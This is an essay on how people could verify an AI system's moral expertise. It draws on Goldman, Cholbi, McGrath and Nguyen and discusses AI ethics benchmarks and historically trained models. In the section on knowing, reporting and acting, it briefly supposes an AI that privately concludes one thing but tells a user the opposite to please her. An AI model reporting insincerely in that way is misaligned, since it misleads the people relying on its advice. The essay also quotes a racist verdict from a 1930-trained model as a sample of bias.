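# How humans could verify that an AI system is a moral expert

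## What a moral expert is and what a novice has to find out

A moral expert, if such a thing exists, is a person or system that answers moral questions, including new ones, far more reliably than most people do. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether moral experts exist and how anyone else could recognise one. The argument once concerned priests and sages, and more recently the ethicists who advise hospitals. It now also concerns AI systems, which people already ask for moral advice and which may come to reason about moral questions better than the people asking. Those people then need evidence that a system's answers are correct and not just persuasive.

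Suppose a councillor in a coastal town has to vote on Thursday on whether to renew a salmon farm's licence. The farm employs ninety people, and the town has little other work for them. She has read the reports on what crowding and parasites do to the fish, but she does not know how to weigh that against the jobs. She asks an AI system, which tells her without hedging to vote against renewal and says the question is not close. This surprises her. She can follow the reasons it gives, but she cannot tell whether they justify the conclusion.

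In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Princeton philosopher distinguishes two kinds of moral deference, which means adopting someone else's moral view as one's own belief on their word. Deference is impure when the other person only has more non-moral information, as when a student believes a history lecturer about which Nazi was the worst. It is pure when both people share all the facts and one still adopts the other's moral view because she thinks the other's moral judgment is better. The councillor's deference would be impure if the system only knew more than she does about how fish feel pain. But she has the facts, so if she votes against the farm on the system's word, she is treating it as an expert in morality itself.

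### What expertise consists in

Much later work on expertise builds on or argues with the account in Goldman's *Experts* (2001). Goldman distinguishes reputational experts, whom people widely believe to be experts, rightly or wrongly, from objective experts. An objective expert must have more true beliefs about a subject than the vast majority of people, or fewer false ones, or both. Goldman also requires a substantial body of true beliefs, a threshold he admits is vague, because someone who avoids a few common errors where nearly everyone is badly wrong is still not an expert. Finally, an expert must be able to use those true beliefs to answer new questions correctly.

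In the moral case, the main concern is the skill. Goldman distinguishes the primary questions of a field, which it exists to answer, from secondary questions about what the evidence is and what prominent people in the field make of it. For example, whether it is wrong to farm salmon is a primary question, while what philosophers have argued about fish is a secondary one. Goldman counts someone who has mastered only the secondary questions as an expert in a weak sense. Current language models plausibly have this weak expertise already, because their training text includes a great deal of moral philosophy, but it does not help the councillor much.

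An AI system may have no beliefs, but *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that it can be an authority without them by being reliable and better placed to find things out. On that view, "true beliefs" can be read as "correct answers" with little loss of meaning.

The definition itself has a more serious problem. Grundmann, in *Experts*, points out that requiring "more true beliefs or fewer false ones" than most people would count someone as an expert who suspends judgment on nearly everything and so makes few mistakes. Requiring both would exclude real experts, who form beliefs about many questions that most people never consider and so end up with more false beliefs than most people have. He thinks the case of a free rider defeats any definition based on true belief. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, immediately answers whatever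 Max asks. Max's answers are almost always right, but he is plainly not a mathematician. Grundmann instead proposes that an expert must have more evidence than most people, reason from it more skillfully, and be sufficiently competent as a result of both.

An AI system that had absorbed the moral views of thoughtful people might be in Max's position. This would matter to the councillor only if her question were new, because no thoughtful person would have already worked through a similar case. But Grundmann also counts the Indian mathematician Ramanujan as an expert, although he grasped the answers to hard problems without having proofs of them. If Grundmann is right, a moral expert might give correct verdicts that it cannot explain, and a test of explanations alone would miss it.

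A reputation for moral expertise is easier to acquire than the competence, and AI systems have started to acquire it. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that people rated a model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. This finding is about perceived expertise, which can differ from competence. Grundmann notes that charlatans have the reputation without the competence, and unrecognised geniuses the reverse. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, by Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, cites a survey of more than four thousand philosophers in which a vast majority said they believed in moral expertise. Almost half credited philosophers with both better analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right on particular occasions. Philosophers' views on the matter call for some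 caution, since this answer flatters their own profession.

### The novice's position

Goldman calls the councillor's difficulty the novice-expert problem. A novice cannot settle the questions at issue by her own judgment, and this remains true while she chooses whom to trust. She may lack the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to decide. The problem is how she can still have good reason to trust one claimed expert over another. Scientists can judge a colleague against their own opinions on the subject, but a novice either has no such opinions or does not trust them enough. The councillor is an unusual novice because she has plenty of moral opinions and holds some of them very firmly, such as that it would be wrong to torture the fish for fun. But she has no judgment on this particular question that she would be willing to rely on.

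The problem is much older than its name and appears in Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927). Critias proposes that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what knowledge is. Socrates asks how that would help anyone tell a real doctor from a pretender. Someone who knew only what knowledge is could perhaps see that the doctor knows something. To find out whether he knows medicine, they would have to examine cases of health and disease and judge whether the doctor's words are true and his acts right. Socrates argues that nobody could do that without the medical art, so a patient who lacks it could not unmask a false doctor and only another doctor could.

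The philosopher John Hardwig reached a related conclusion in 1985, that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman grants that the layperson lacks the expert's reasons, but she may still have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert has good ones, and she should look for those. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, requires a little less, observing that an adviser only needs to be right about the question at hand, not about every moral question. That helps with a friend who has lived through a similar dilemma, but it helps less with an AI system, because most of the evidence that it is right about a particular question will have to come from how it does in general.

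The weak step in Socrates' argument is the claim that judging a doctor's results takes medical knowledge, since patients can often see whether they get better. Goldman builds on this by distinguishing esoteric from exoteric statements. A statement is exoteric for a novice if she can check it, and esoteric if she can't, either because she doesn't understand its vocabulary or because she understands it but has no way to tell whether it is true. Whether a statement is esoteric depends on the position of the person considering it, so it can change over time.

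His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Today this statement is esoteric for almost everyone, since only astronomers can work out whether it is true. On the day, anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. If the same people repeatedly get such predictions right, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that they have some way of knowing that she lacks. Luck becomes a poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works out of thousands.

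Some of what the system told the councillor may be checkable later, as an eclipse prediction is. If it predicted that most of the ninety workers would find other jobs within two years, the town will find out whether they did. But no later observation will show whether the farm is morally wrong. McGrath draws the same contrast in the interview with Pierson and Gibert. One can learn which of two weather apps is more reliable by going outside, but to learn whether the utilitarian Peter Singer or the Kantian Christine Korsgaard is the more reliable moral judge, one has to use one's own moral judgment, which is not an independent check. She takes this to be a difference of degree and thinks that some evidence about moral reliability is available. Others are more pessimistic, including Michael Cholbi, who writes of a "credentials problem", and C. Thi Nguyen, who writes of "cognitive islands".

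### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have about rival experts. Each has a counterpart for AI systems.

- Arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'. For an AI system this means the reasoning it supplies with a verdict, or a debate between two systems.
- Agreement from other experts. Other AI systems can answer the same question, though systems with similar training may only echo one another.
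- Appraisal by other experts, of which degrees and licences are a special case. The nearest equivalent is an evaluation to which specialists contribute, such as *MoReBench* (2025), which examines models' moral reasoning on written dilemmas, some of them by experts.
- Interests and biases. A system draws no salary, but a company sells it, and its training may have rewarded answers that please.
- Track record. This covers the system's past moral verdicts and also its success in other fields where people can check the answers.

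Goldman thinks that track record may be the best of these. Interests are often the easiest to learn about, and they can matter a good deal. He cites research on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. The five also depend on each other. Goldman argues that once track records have established that a few people are experts, a novice can extend some trust to the people those experts train or vouch for. Without track records, the other kinds of evidence have less support. Bina and colleagues raise this problem for ethics in particular, because qualifications, reputation and consensus all presuppose some agreement on how to measure reliability, and people do not agree on how to measure it in ethics.

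Even when a track record is available, people may not use it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had participants interact with a real language model that they had altered to give either apt advice or inappropriate and tangential advice. The participants then received recommendations, ostensibly from the same model, on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. The model's earlier performance had no detectable effect on how much its advice influenced them. The dilemmas were low-stakes, and people might be more selective about advice on a vote that would eliminate ninety jobs. Still, the experiment is a reason to ask separately what evidence would justify trust and what leads people to trust.

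### Knowing, reporting and acting

A test of moral expertise might aim to show that an AI system knows the right answer, that it sincerely reports the answer it has reached, or that it acts on that answer. A system that does well at one of these may still fail at the others.

Goldman notes that an expert with something to gain may lie about what she knows, or may be sincere but hold an opinion biased by that interest. The novice hears the same false statement either way. An AI system could likewise conclude that the farm should close but tell the councillor the opposite, because its training had favoured answers that users like to hear. Or it could have reached the wrong conclusion and reported it sincerely. A question-and-answer test records only the output, which depends on both knowledge and sincerity.

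Bina and colleagues describe two conceptions of the moral expert that philosophers have mostly discussed in separate debates. In the first, the expert is an epistemic authority who judges moral questions better than most people and can guide them. Schaefer and Savulescu's version lists the capacities this requires: logic, a grasp of moral concepts, command of the facts, willingness to revise one's opinions, empathy, and freedom from bias. Proponents of this conception do not claim that philosophers' training makes them better people. In the second, the expert is a skilled agent who behaves well, whether or not she can explain her actions. Bina and colleagues conclude that both are real kinds of expertise and that a person can have either one without the other.

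AI developers sometimes aim at conduct as well as judgment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Good answers in a test of moral advice would not show that a model had met that standard. The councillor does not need a system that meets it, because she will cast the vote herself and needs only correct, honest advice. If the town let the system make its licensing decisions, she would also need to know how it acts.

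### What there is to be right about

All of this assumes that there is something to know. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. On this view, if closing the farm is right, it would still be right even if everyone disapproved. Moral anti-realists deny this. They think either that moral truth depends on attitudes or that there is no moral truth. Goldman's definition counts true beliefs, so it fits most easily with realism, on which the system would be right about the salmon in much the same way as an astronomer is right about an eclipse.

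Rejecting moral realism does not by itself rule out moral experts. McGrath, a realist, argues that if a theory allows that people can get moral questions wrong, it also allows that some people get them wrong less often than others. Bina and colleagues take no side on whether there are moral facts and ask instead whether people could agree on criteria for whom to trust. But rejecting realism does change what it means to say that the system "got it right", and therefore what a test of that claim would have to measure.

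Identifying an expert does not settle whether one should defer to it. Lange treats the weight a recognised authority deserves as a separate question, and argues that an AI system's output should add to a user's own reasons, not replace them. The best-known worry about moral deference is that it brings no moral understanding. Hills describes this understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining in one's own words why a verdict is right and reaching the right verdict in a similar case. A councillor who votes against the farm only because the system told her to may have neither ability.

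## Why morality may offer no test that a novice can apply

People who know no astronomy can check a predicted eclipse by watching for it. It is hard to find a similar test for a moral verdict. What happens to the ninety workers would test only the system's forecasts. Whether the councillor regrets her vote in five years' time at least concerns the vote itself. But to regret a vote is partly to judge that it was wrong, and she would make that judgment with the same moral sense that she did not trust when she asked for advice.

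Philosophers have given more general reasons to doubt that a good test exists, although there may be one that nobody has thought of. The best-known reason concerns the people who need the advice.

### The credentials problem

Michael Cholbi set out the credentials problem in 2007. He allows that moral experts may exist and that they could recognise one another. His argument is about everyone else:

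1. A moral expert does not need anyone else's moral expertise.
2. Someone who is not a moral expert cannot tell whether advice about a complex moral situation is correct.
3. Someone who cannot tell whether the advice is correct cannot tell whether the adviser is an expert.
4. Therefore, nobody who needs a moral expert can identify one.

Cholbi thinks a novice can't identify a moral expert even by examining an adviser's reasons as well as her verdicts, as Nguyen explains in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. A fake expert will give bad moral reasons, but it takes moral expertise to tell them from good ones. Car repair is different, because someone who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts.

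A novice could rely on a degree or licence, but would then need a reason to trust whoever awards it. Nguyen accepts an aeronautical engineer's licence because planes rarely fall down, which gives him a reason to trust the profession that issues it. A licence in ethics has no comparable record of visible success to support it. Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018) observe in *Moral Expertise* that degrees and fellowships for hospital ethicists are multiplying while people still dispute what sort of expertise they certify. A doctorate in moral philosophy is good evidence that its holder can explain the theories and controversies, but weaker evidence that she gives correct advice. Credentials may certify general abilities, such as clear reasoning, that make correct moral answers more likely, but the novice would need some evidence for this, since, as Nguyen notes, citing the philosopher Julia Driver,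 seeming intelligent is a poor guide to moral expertise.

Cholbi also thinks that real moral experts must be moved by their own moral knowledge. Someone who reliably gave correct and well-justified advice but did not care about following it would not qualify. A novice can use this requirement to identify some hypocrites, because conduct is easier to observe than knowledge. She can often see, for example, whether a person who preaches generosity gives any money away. But the test rules out only hypocrites, and a sincere fanatic would easily pass it. Nguyen notes that the requirement plays no part in the argument about credentials.

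The requirement can also be disputed. Watson and Guidry-Grimes cite a reading of John Stuart Mill on which someone can know what is right without being motivated to do it. They also cite Driver's example of Satan, who might have superior moral knowledge and still be a bad adviser because he is deceitful. If the example makes sense, an expert's motivation affects whether we should believe what the expert tells us, not whether the expert knows what is right. Either way, the requirement would give the councillor little evidence, since a system that only answers questions has almost no conduct for her to observe.

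The claim that experts do not need experts is easier to attack. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, defends it by comparing moral experts to quantum physicists. Two physicists may disagree, but each can check the other's reasoning, so neither has to take the other's word. He also considers an objection based on the saying that a lawyer who represents herself has a fool for a client. He replies that a lawyer whose own interests distort her judgment is not an expert in that case, so she is a non-expert deferring to an expert.

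Nguyen describes a man with good moral judgment in general who knows that he misjudges what is racially insensitive. His friend Jed has shown good judgment on all the moral questions where the two can compare their judgments. Jed tells him that his Day of the Dead costume is offensive. The man cannot see why, but he trusts Jed and goes as Thor instead. Cholbi could treat this man as he treats the lawyer and call him a non-expert about race. In that case, a non-expert has identified an expert by checking Jed's judgment on related questions. If the man counts as an expert, an expert has needed another expert. Either way, one of Cholbi's premises is false.

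The example assumes that people who judge well on some moral questions tend to judge well on others. That assumption is plausible for Jed, but it would need separate support for an AI system, whose strengths and weaknesses may follow a different pattern from a person's. Another of Nguyen's cases assumes less. Samantha takes moments to reach conclusions that take her friend a month, so he defers to her when he has to decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism. The councillor must vote on Thursday, so she could use an adviser like Samantha even if she would eventually have reached the same verdict alone.

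Most people are also far from complete novices in ethics. Cholbi himself says that nearly everyone knows of the presumptions against deceiving or injuring people and in favour of keeping promises, so he requires a moral expert to know considerably more. Nguyen suspects that the credentials problem has more force in macroeconomics, where plenty of people would say they know nothing. The spread of moral knowledge does not show that there can be no moral experts, though some writers have inferred this. Watson and Guidry-Grimes point out that most of us can add 237 to 458, but a mathematician still knows things about addition that we do not.

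Ordinary moral knowledge is enough to dismiss an adviser who recommends torture. It is less helpful for choosing between two advisers who both get the easy questions right but disagree about the salmon farm. The harder the question, the less a novice's own moral knowledge helps her judge who has answered it correctly. This claim is weaker and more plausible than the claim that nobody can identify a moral expert, which the credentials problem does not establish.

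### McGrath's puzzle

McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, starts from the fact that moral deference seems odd. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, illustrate this with two people who each take someone's word. Luc asks Sarah, who knows geography, where Tartu is, and believes her when she says that it is in Estonia. John asks Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, whether eating meat is permissible, and believes her when she says that it is. Luc has done nothing strange, but John seems to have done something wrong. The puzzle for moral realists then runs as follows:

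1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious.
3. Deferring about morality does seem suspicious.
4. Therefore, moral realism is false.

McGrath calls the puzzle formidable and does not claim to solve it definitively. It arises only for pure deference, which in this argument requires that the two people share the non-moral facts and have equally sound judgment. Nobody minds if John asks Stephanie which charity saves the most lives per dollar, or asks her to grade a student who has annoyed him all term. Deference seems suspicious when, for example, John slaps a colleague for interpreting his question uncharitably and can say in his defence only that Stephanie told him it was permissible. Davia and Palmira add that the puzzle threatens any view on which the answer to a moral question does not depend on who is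 asked, not just realism. One such view is Korsgaard's, which derives moral requirements from what it takes to be an agent.

Realists could explain why John's deference seems odd by pointing to the lack of an independent check. Luc could look at a map, but McGrath writes, in a line that Nguyen quotes, that in ethics "we possess no analogue to an eye exam" to show whose moral vision is good. If so, there may well be moral facts and people who know them, but John would still have no good reason to think that Stephanie is one of those people.

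This explanation fits two non-moral cases that Davia and Palmira also find suspicious: deferring to someone about whether God exists and about whether capital punishment deters crime. In both, it is hard to establish who is reliable. But it does not explain their case of Dave, who takes Dana's word for it that torturing babies is wrong. Nobody doubts that Dana is right, yet it is very strange that Dave needs to ask.

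McGrath's preferred explanation would apply to Dave. She suggests that people aim to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and someone who only defers does not grasp those reasons. Davia and Palmira object that deference can seem suspicious even when the person who defers loses no understanding. They imagine someone who will discuss her decision afterwards with a panel of excellent moral philosophers, and so will come to understand it whether or not she defers now. They think her deferring would still seem suspicious, though not everyone will share that intuition. If McGrath is right, moral deference seems odd because the person who defers lacks the understanding that Hills describes, and it would still seem odd even if a perfect test showed that the system was reliable.

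Davia and Palmira explain the oddness differently, arguing that nobody should defer completely to an epistemic peer on any subject. They use a standard definition of epistemic peers as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. John and Stephanie are peers because pure deference requires them to have the same facts and equally sound judgment. Some philosophers think people who disagree with a peer should split the difference or suspend judgment, and others think they should hold firm. None of these views implies that John should drop his own reasoning and adopt Stephanie's conclusion.

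This solution assumes that Stephanie has no further, irreducibly moral evidence that John lacks. Davia and Palmira argue that anyone who uses the puzzle against realism has to grant this, but they accept that realists who believe in irreducible moral facts need an extra premise about how people come to know them. They also say that moral experts may exist outside the suspicious cases. Their account is therefore no objection to deferring to an AI system that reasons better than its user, because the two would not be peers. The councillor's deference could be reasonable if she had grounds for thinking that the system's judgment was better than hers, but the puzzle does not help her find them.

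### Cognitive islands

Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test of expertise that novices can apply and no link to another field that has such a test.

Many fields fail the first condition and are easy to check. Anyone can hand a supposed axe-thrower an axe and point to a target. Particle physics has no such test, since most people cannot judge a claim about subatomic particles. But nuclear engineers depend on particle physics, and everyone can see whether a reactor works. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this "indirect calibration", and it keeps particle physics from being an island. Applied to ethics, the argument is:

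1. A novice can identify an expert in a field only if the field has a test whose results novices can read, or a link to another field that has one.
2. Ethics has no such test, because it takes moral judgment to recognise good moral advice.
3. Ethics has no such link, because no non-moral field depends on its results.
4. Therefore, a novice cannot identify a moral expert.

Nguyen thinks ethics is probably an island but does not try to prove it. He allows that there may be no perfect islands and that isolation comes in degrees. He argues only briefly that ethics lacks a link to other fields, and he considers only whether those fields use its results. He does not ask whether those who reason well about ethics also tend to do well in some field where people can check the answers, such as mathematics or forecasting.

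Combined with Cholbi's premise that only novices need experts, the argument would imply that expert moral advice is useless to everyone. Nguyen rejects this conclusion. If music is an island too, the same reasoning implies that trained musicians gain nothing from one another's advice, yet Nguyen, who has musical training, asks other musicians for advice all the time. The argument applies only to an absolute novice. People with some moral competence can do more, as the cases of Jed and Samantha show. They can also ask a sensitive friend whether a spouse's remark was hurtful. They can take some reassurance when their friends say nothing, since good friends would speak up if someone were behaving badly.

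Nguyen argues that such a person can still rate an adviser above herself if she also considers how they came to agree. If she judged advisers only by whether they agree with her, every disagreement would count against the adviser. Nguyen imagines an academic adviser, Scott, whose arguments repeatedly turn out, on reflection, to be better than the ones Nguyen started with. That is a reason to think Scott is the better judge, although a skilled enough persuader might leave the same impression.

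All these methods rely on the moral judgment of the person using them. If that judgment is poor, using the methods makes things worse, a result Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. People are at risk of this if they use experts to check their moral beliefs, use those same beliefs to choose the experts, and have no other way to find out that the beliefs and the experts are wrong. For example, a Ku Klux Klan member will probably choose a bad moral adviser, who will lead him further astray.

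Ordinary mistakes can start the same process. Suppose that the councillor gives far too little weight to animal suffering, and that she tests two AI systems on ten yes-or-no questions about the treatment of animals, seven of which she would get wrong herself. A system that got all ten right would agree with her on only three, while a system that shared her views would agree on all ten, so she would choose the worse system. When it then told her that the fish hardly matter, she would take this as expert confirmation of her own view. By the time she chose the next system, she would be more confident and more often wrong. Nguyen stresses that none of this requires laziness or bad faith.

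Trusting everyone equally would avoid the trap, but it can also spread false beliefs. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people were open to influence from everyone. True beliefs spread only if the people who were more confident were also more often right. Otherwise, the most deeply entrenched beliefs spread.

A councillor whose own judgment is good can escape the echo chamber, but she still has to defend her vote to the rest of the council. Nguyen distinguishes one person's reason for trusting an expert from what he calls a public licence, a method of evaluating experts that all sides of a dispute accept. He thinks a public licence is what McGrath finds missing in ethics, and that an island can never have one while people on it disagree substantially. If the members who worry about jobs and the members who worry about fish each pick the system whose past advice seemed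 sensible to them, they will pick different systems.

### Whether other fields are any better off

On Nguyen's account, novices have more difficulty identifying experts in ethics than in fields like engineering. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that they have serious difficulty in those fields too. He examines Goldman's five kinds of evidence and concludes that, when experts seriously disagree, a novice would already need expertise to use any of them well.

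Levy points out that a novice may be unable to judge an expert's track record, which is the evidence Goldman favoured. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Comparing notes with friends who use other mechanics would not settle it, because they may drive differently. Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they do not depend on one another too much, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much is too much. For example, a biologist properly relies on evolutionary theory without being an expert in it, but a sceptic might see this as groupthink. Checking experts' interests may not help a novice either, because each side in the dispute over climate change accuses the other of being motivated by money.

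Levy compares the novice to an expert who makes judgments outside her field, such as a scientist who studies the evolution of viruses judging whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing and treat it as a reason to discount the judgment. A novice who decides between rival experts does much the same thing with less preparation, so her decision deserves no more confidence than the trespassing expert's.

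Levy does not want people to stop using Goldman's kinds of evidence, but he thinks this evidence can only extend trust that people already have, not create it. For example, checking degrees helps someone who trusts reputable universities find a reliable climatologist, but it leads someone who trusts unreliable institutions to a crank, however carefully they check. Levy would therefore put less effort into advising novices and more into changing their surroundings so that reliable sources are easier to find, much as trade associations and regulation made it safer to buy from strangers.

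His argument is strongest for long-running disputes. He notes that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually read it and settled the dispute. The remaining disputes are the ones that easy tests could not settle, so they may make novices look more helpless than they are. A new AI system has not been through this process, and an easy test that nobody has tried might reveal a lot about it. The argument also doesn't affect the simplest cases, such as the eclipse and the car that starts.

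This problem is more serious in ethics. If ethics has no simple test for expertise, Levy's argument suggests that the approval of other experts or a lack of obvious bias cannot replace one, because these only extend trust that the novice already had good reason to place in someone. Changing the novice's surroundings would not help by itself either, since an institution that promoted reliable moral advisers would first have to identify them.

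To test a supposed moral expert, a novice needs a result she can check without trusting either the expert or her own judgment on the disputed question. If ethics has no such results, it needs a sound link to a field that does. Particle physics has a sound link to nuclear reactors, which would probably not work if physicists were badly wrong about how particles behave. To use an AI system's success at forecasting as evidence of its moral expertise, someone would likewise have to show that a system with poor moral judgment would probably have forecast badly.

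## Checking an AI's verdicts against moral judgments already held

The councillor could start by asking the system questions whose answers she already knows, such as whether it is wrong to torture a fish for fun, or whether she may break a promise to a constituent because keeping it has become a nuisance. If the system got fifty such questions right, she might feel safer trusting it about the salmon farm. This is the most direct test of moral expertise, and many published tests of AI systems are versions of it.

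### The councillor's judgments as an answer key

Goldman takes his description of the method from Kitcher, who studied how scientists decide which colleagues to believe. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's claims with her own opinions on the subject. In indirect calibration, she judges the colleague by the opinions of other scientists, whom she has already checked directly. (Nguyen applies the term "indirect calibration" to links between whole fields.) Both methods start from the scientist's own opinions about the subject, so a complete novice cannot use either.

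But most people are not complete novices in ethics, and Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, suggests that they do at least somewhat better than chance on moral questions. If so, the councillor can use their own judgments to check the AI's verdicts, although some of those judgments will be wrong.

The key's usefulness depends on how many mistakes it contains. Suppose she asks two systems 100 yes-or-no questions. One system is right 95% of the time, the other is right 60% of the time, and neither tends to share her mistakes. If she is right 60% of the time, the better system will match about 59 of her answers, because it matches her when both are right or both are wrong (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59). The worse system will match about 52. Luck can easily shift such a score by five points, so she could not confidently tell them apart. If she is right 98% of the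 time, the expected scores are 93 and 60, and the difference is obvious. If she is wrong more often than right, the better system will tend to score lower, which is how Nguyen's runaway echo chamber starts.

She should therefore ask about the cases she is surest of. But everyone else is sure of most of them too, and a system can learn what everyone thinks without any moral insight.

### What the published tests measured

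Researchers have built much larger answer keys from many people's judgments. The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has more than 130,000 examples, many of them short descriptions of conduct that a model must classify as acceptable or wrong. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put its Delphi model online. Delphi was trained on a large collection of human moral judgments and gave a verdict on any situation a user typed in. Other tests use answers from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who behaved badly.

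Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that such tests confuse predicting human verdicts with reasoning well about morality. They imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce people's errors, such as the belief that multiplication always makes a number larger, so nobody would call it good at mathematics. They think Delphi similarly modelled common moral intuitions effectively but had no deeper competence.

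They also describe experiments in which models got "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. The experimenters could reverse a model's verdict by rewording the question without changing its moral content. Rewording is a useful test because the tester hardly needs to know the right answers. If a system approves of an act under one description and condemns it under an equivalent one, one of the verdicts is wrong, even if the councillor can't tell which. A system that reverses itself on 30% of reworded questions can't be right more than 85% of the time across both wordings. But the test only detects inconsistency, so a system with consistently bad opinions would pass. The models in those experiments are also old now, and errors in newer ones may be harder to expose.

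Another difficulty is that current systems often decline to give a verdict. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to judge twelve contested practices, including euthanasia and capital punishment. In 94 of 300 attempts it commented on the question instead of taking a side, so they restricted it to answers that did. A test that restricts answers in this way may score a verdict that the system would never have given to the councillor.

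### Telling an expert from a mimic

A system that does well on settled questions might be a moral expert, or it might be a mimic that has learned what most people think and repeats it. A likelihood ratio shows whether a test can distinguish the two. It is the probability of the test result if the system is an expert, divided by the probability of that result if the system is a mimic.

Suppose an expert and a mimic would each match common opinion on 98% of settled cases. Then a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.98 and a mismatch has a ratio of 0.02/0.02, both of which equal 1. The councillor therefore can't learn from the system's score which of the two she is dealing with, however many questions of this kind she asks. The test is still good at ruling out worse systems. Ten matches in a row favour an expert over a system that guesses at random by more than 800 to 1.

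An expert and a mimic give different answers mainly where common opinion is wrong, so cases in which most people were wrong and later changed their minds can help tell them apart. If an expert would have been right in 80% of these cases and a mimic of the earlier opinion in 20%, each right answer multiplies the odds that the system is an expert by 4, and each wrong answer divides them by 4. Four right answers out of five give a likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 64. If the councillor began with a 10% probability that the system was an expert, or odds of 1 to 9, the odds would rise to 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%. With three right out of five, the probability would be only about 31%.

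I chose these percentages to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody knows the real ones.

The result also assumes that the mimic has not seen the corrected opinion and that the five cases are independent. The first assumption fails for any ordinary AI system asked about slavery, because a mimic of today's opinion condemns slavery as readily as an expert does.

### Models that have read only old books

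The natural remedy is to train a system only on texts from before a moral change and see whether it anticipates the change, for example by condemning slavery or the subjection of women. Several groups have trained language models from scratch on old texts, though mostly for other purposes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares English models whose training texts end between 1875 and 1930. One of the largest is Talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published before 1930.

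None of these models can be used to answer the question about slavery. Even the earliest cutoff, 1875, comes after abolition in the British Empire and the United States, so the training texts already contain the view that slavery is wrong.

Talkie's verdicts on other subjects can at least be compared with later opinion. Yakura and colleagues had Talkie and GPT-5.5 complete the same twelve sentences, adapted from old survey questions, with a verdict and a reason. The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten. For example, Talkie called marriage between people of different races unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Talkie seems to be repeating the mistakes of 1930 along with the other views it imitates from that time.

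However, it is weak evidence about moral foresight, which Yakura and colleagues were not trying to measure. They were testing whether contact with Talkie changes how people today see the past, and they deliberately chose contested topics. Several of these, such as abortion and euthanasia, still have no agreed answer, so nobody can establish whether Talkie's verdicts on them are right. Talkie also may not reproduce the views of its period well. On the eight items that came from Gallup polls, its verdict agreed with the oldest available poll result only five times, although those polls were all taken after its training texts were written.

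Talkie's failure also doesn't show that a better reasoner would have failed with the same books. Talkie is much smaller than GPT-5.5, and Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from Talkie only in its training cutoff. Developers of historical models also tend to want them to imitate their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models of Polish writing from before 1918, one of which continued a period phrase about the "Jewish question" with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The developers treat such output as evidence that the model learned its sources faithfully. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise presents a Classical Chinese model that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. A fair test would need a model built to answer moral questions correctly rather than to continue a text as a writer of the time would have.

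Such a model, if it reasoned well, could have recognised that the arguments for abolition and women's rights were sound, because advocates published them for decades before they won. But the written record is biased, as *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for models of the past, warns. Enslaved people had far fewer chances to publish than slaveholders did, so the "common opinion" in old books leaves out the views of many of the people who knew most about slavery.

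### Predicting the next century's values

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure directly how well AI systems anticipate moral change. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for the people of each century, and measured the values of these models with about 5,000 questions. In one task, a model learns the preferences of one century after another and scores well if its values are close to those of later centuries.

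The best result, 31.7 out of a possible 45, came from a method that only kept up with each century's preferences. With the same training technique, a method that projected past shifts two centuries ahead scored 30.1. With a different technique, projection scored 29.5 and keeping up scored 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Some of the stand-ins' basic moral values were also very similar across all nine centuries, so a model could get fairly close to future values without foreseeing any change. Qiu and colleagues add that moral progress often seems to depend on new concepts, which are much harder to predict than the continuation of a trend.

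Another problem is that Llama 3 was trained on modern text before the fine-tuning, so even the thirteenth-century stand-in had probably picked up modern views of slavery. When someone asked it how God relates to the king, it answered that many monarchies regard the king as God's appointee, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject.

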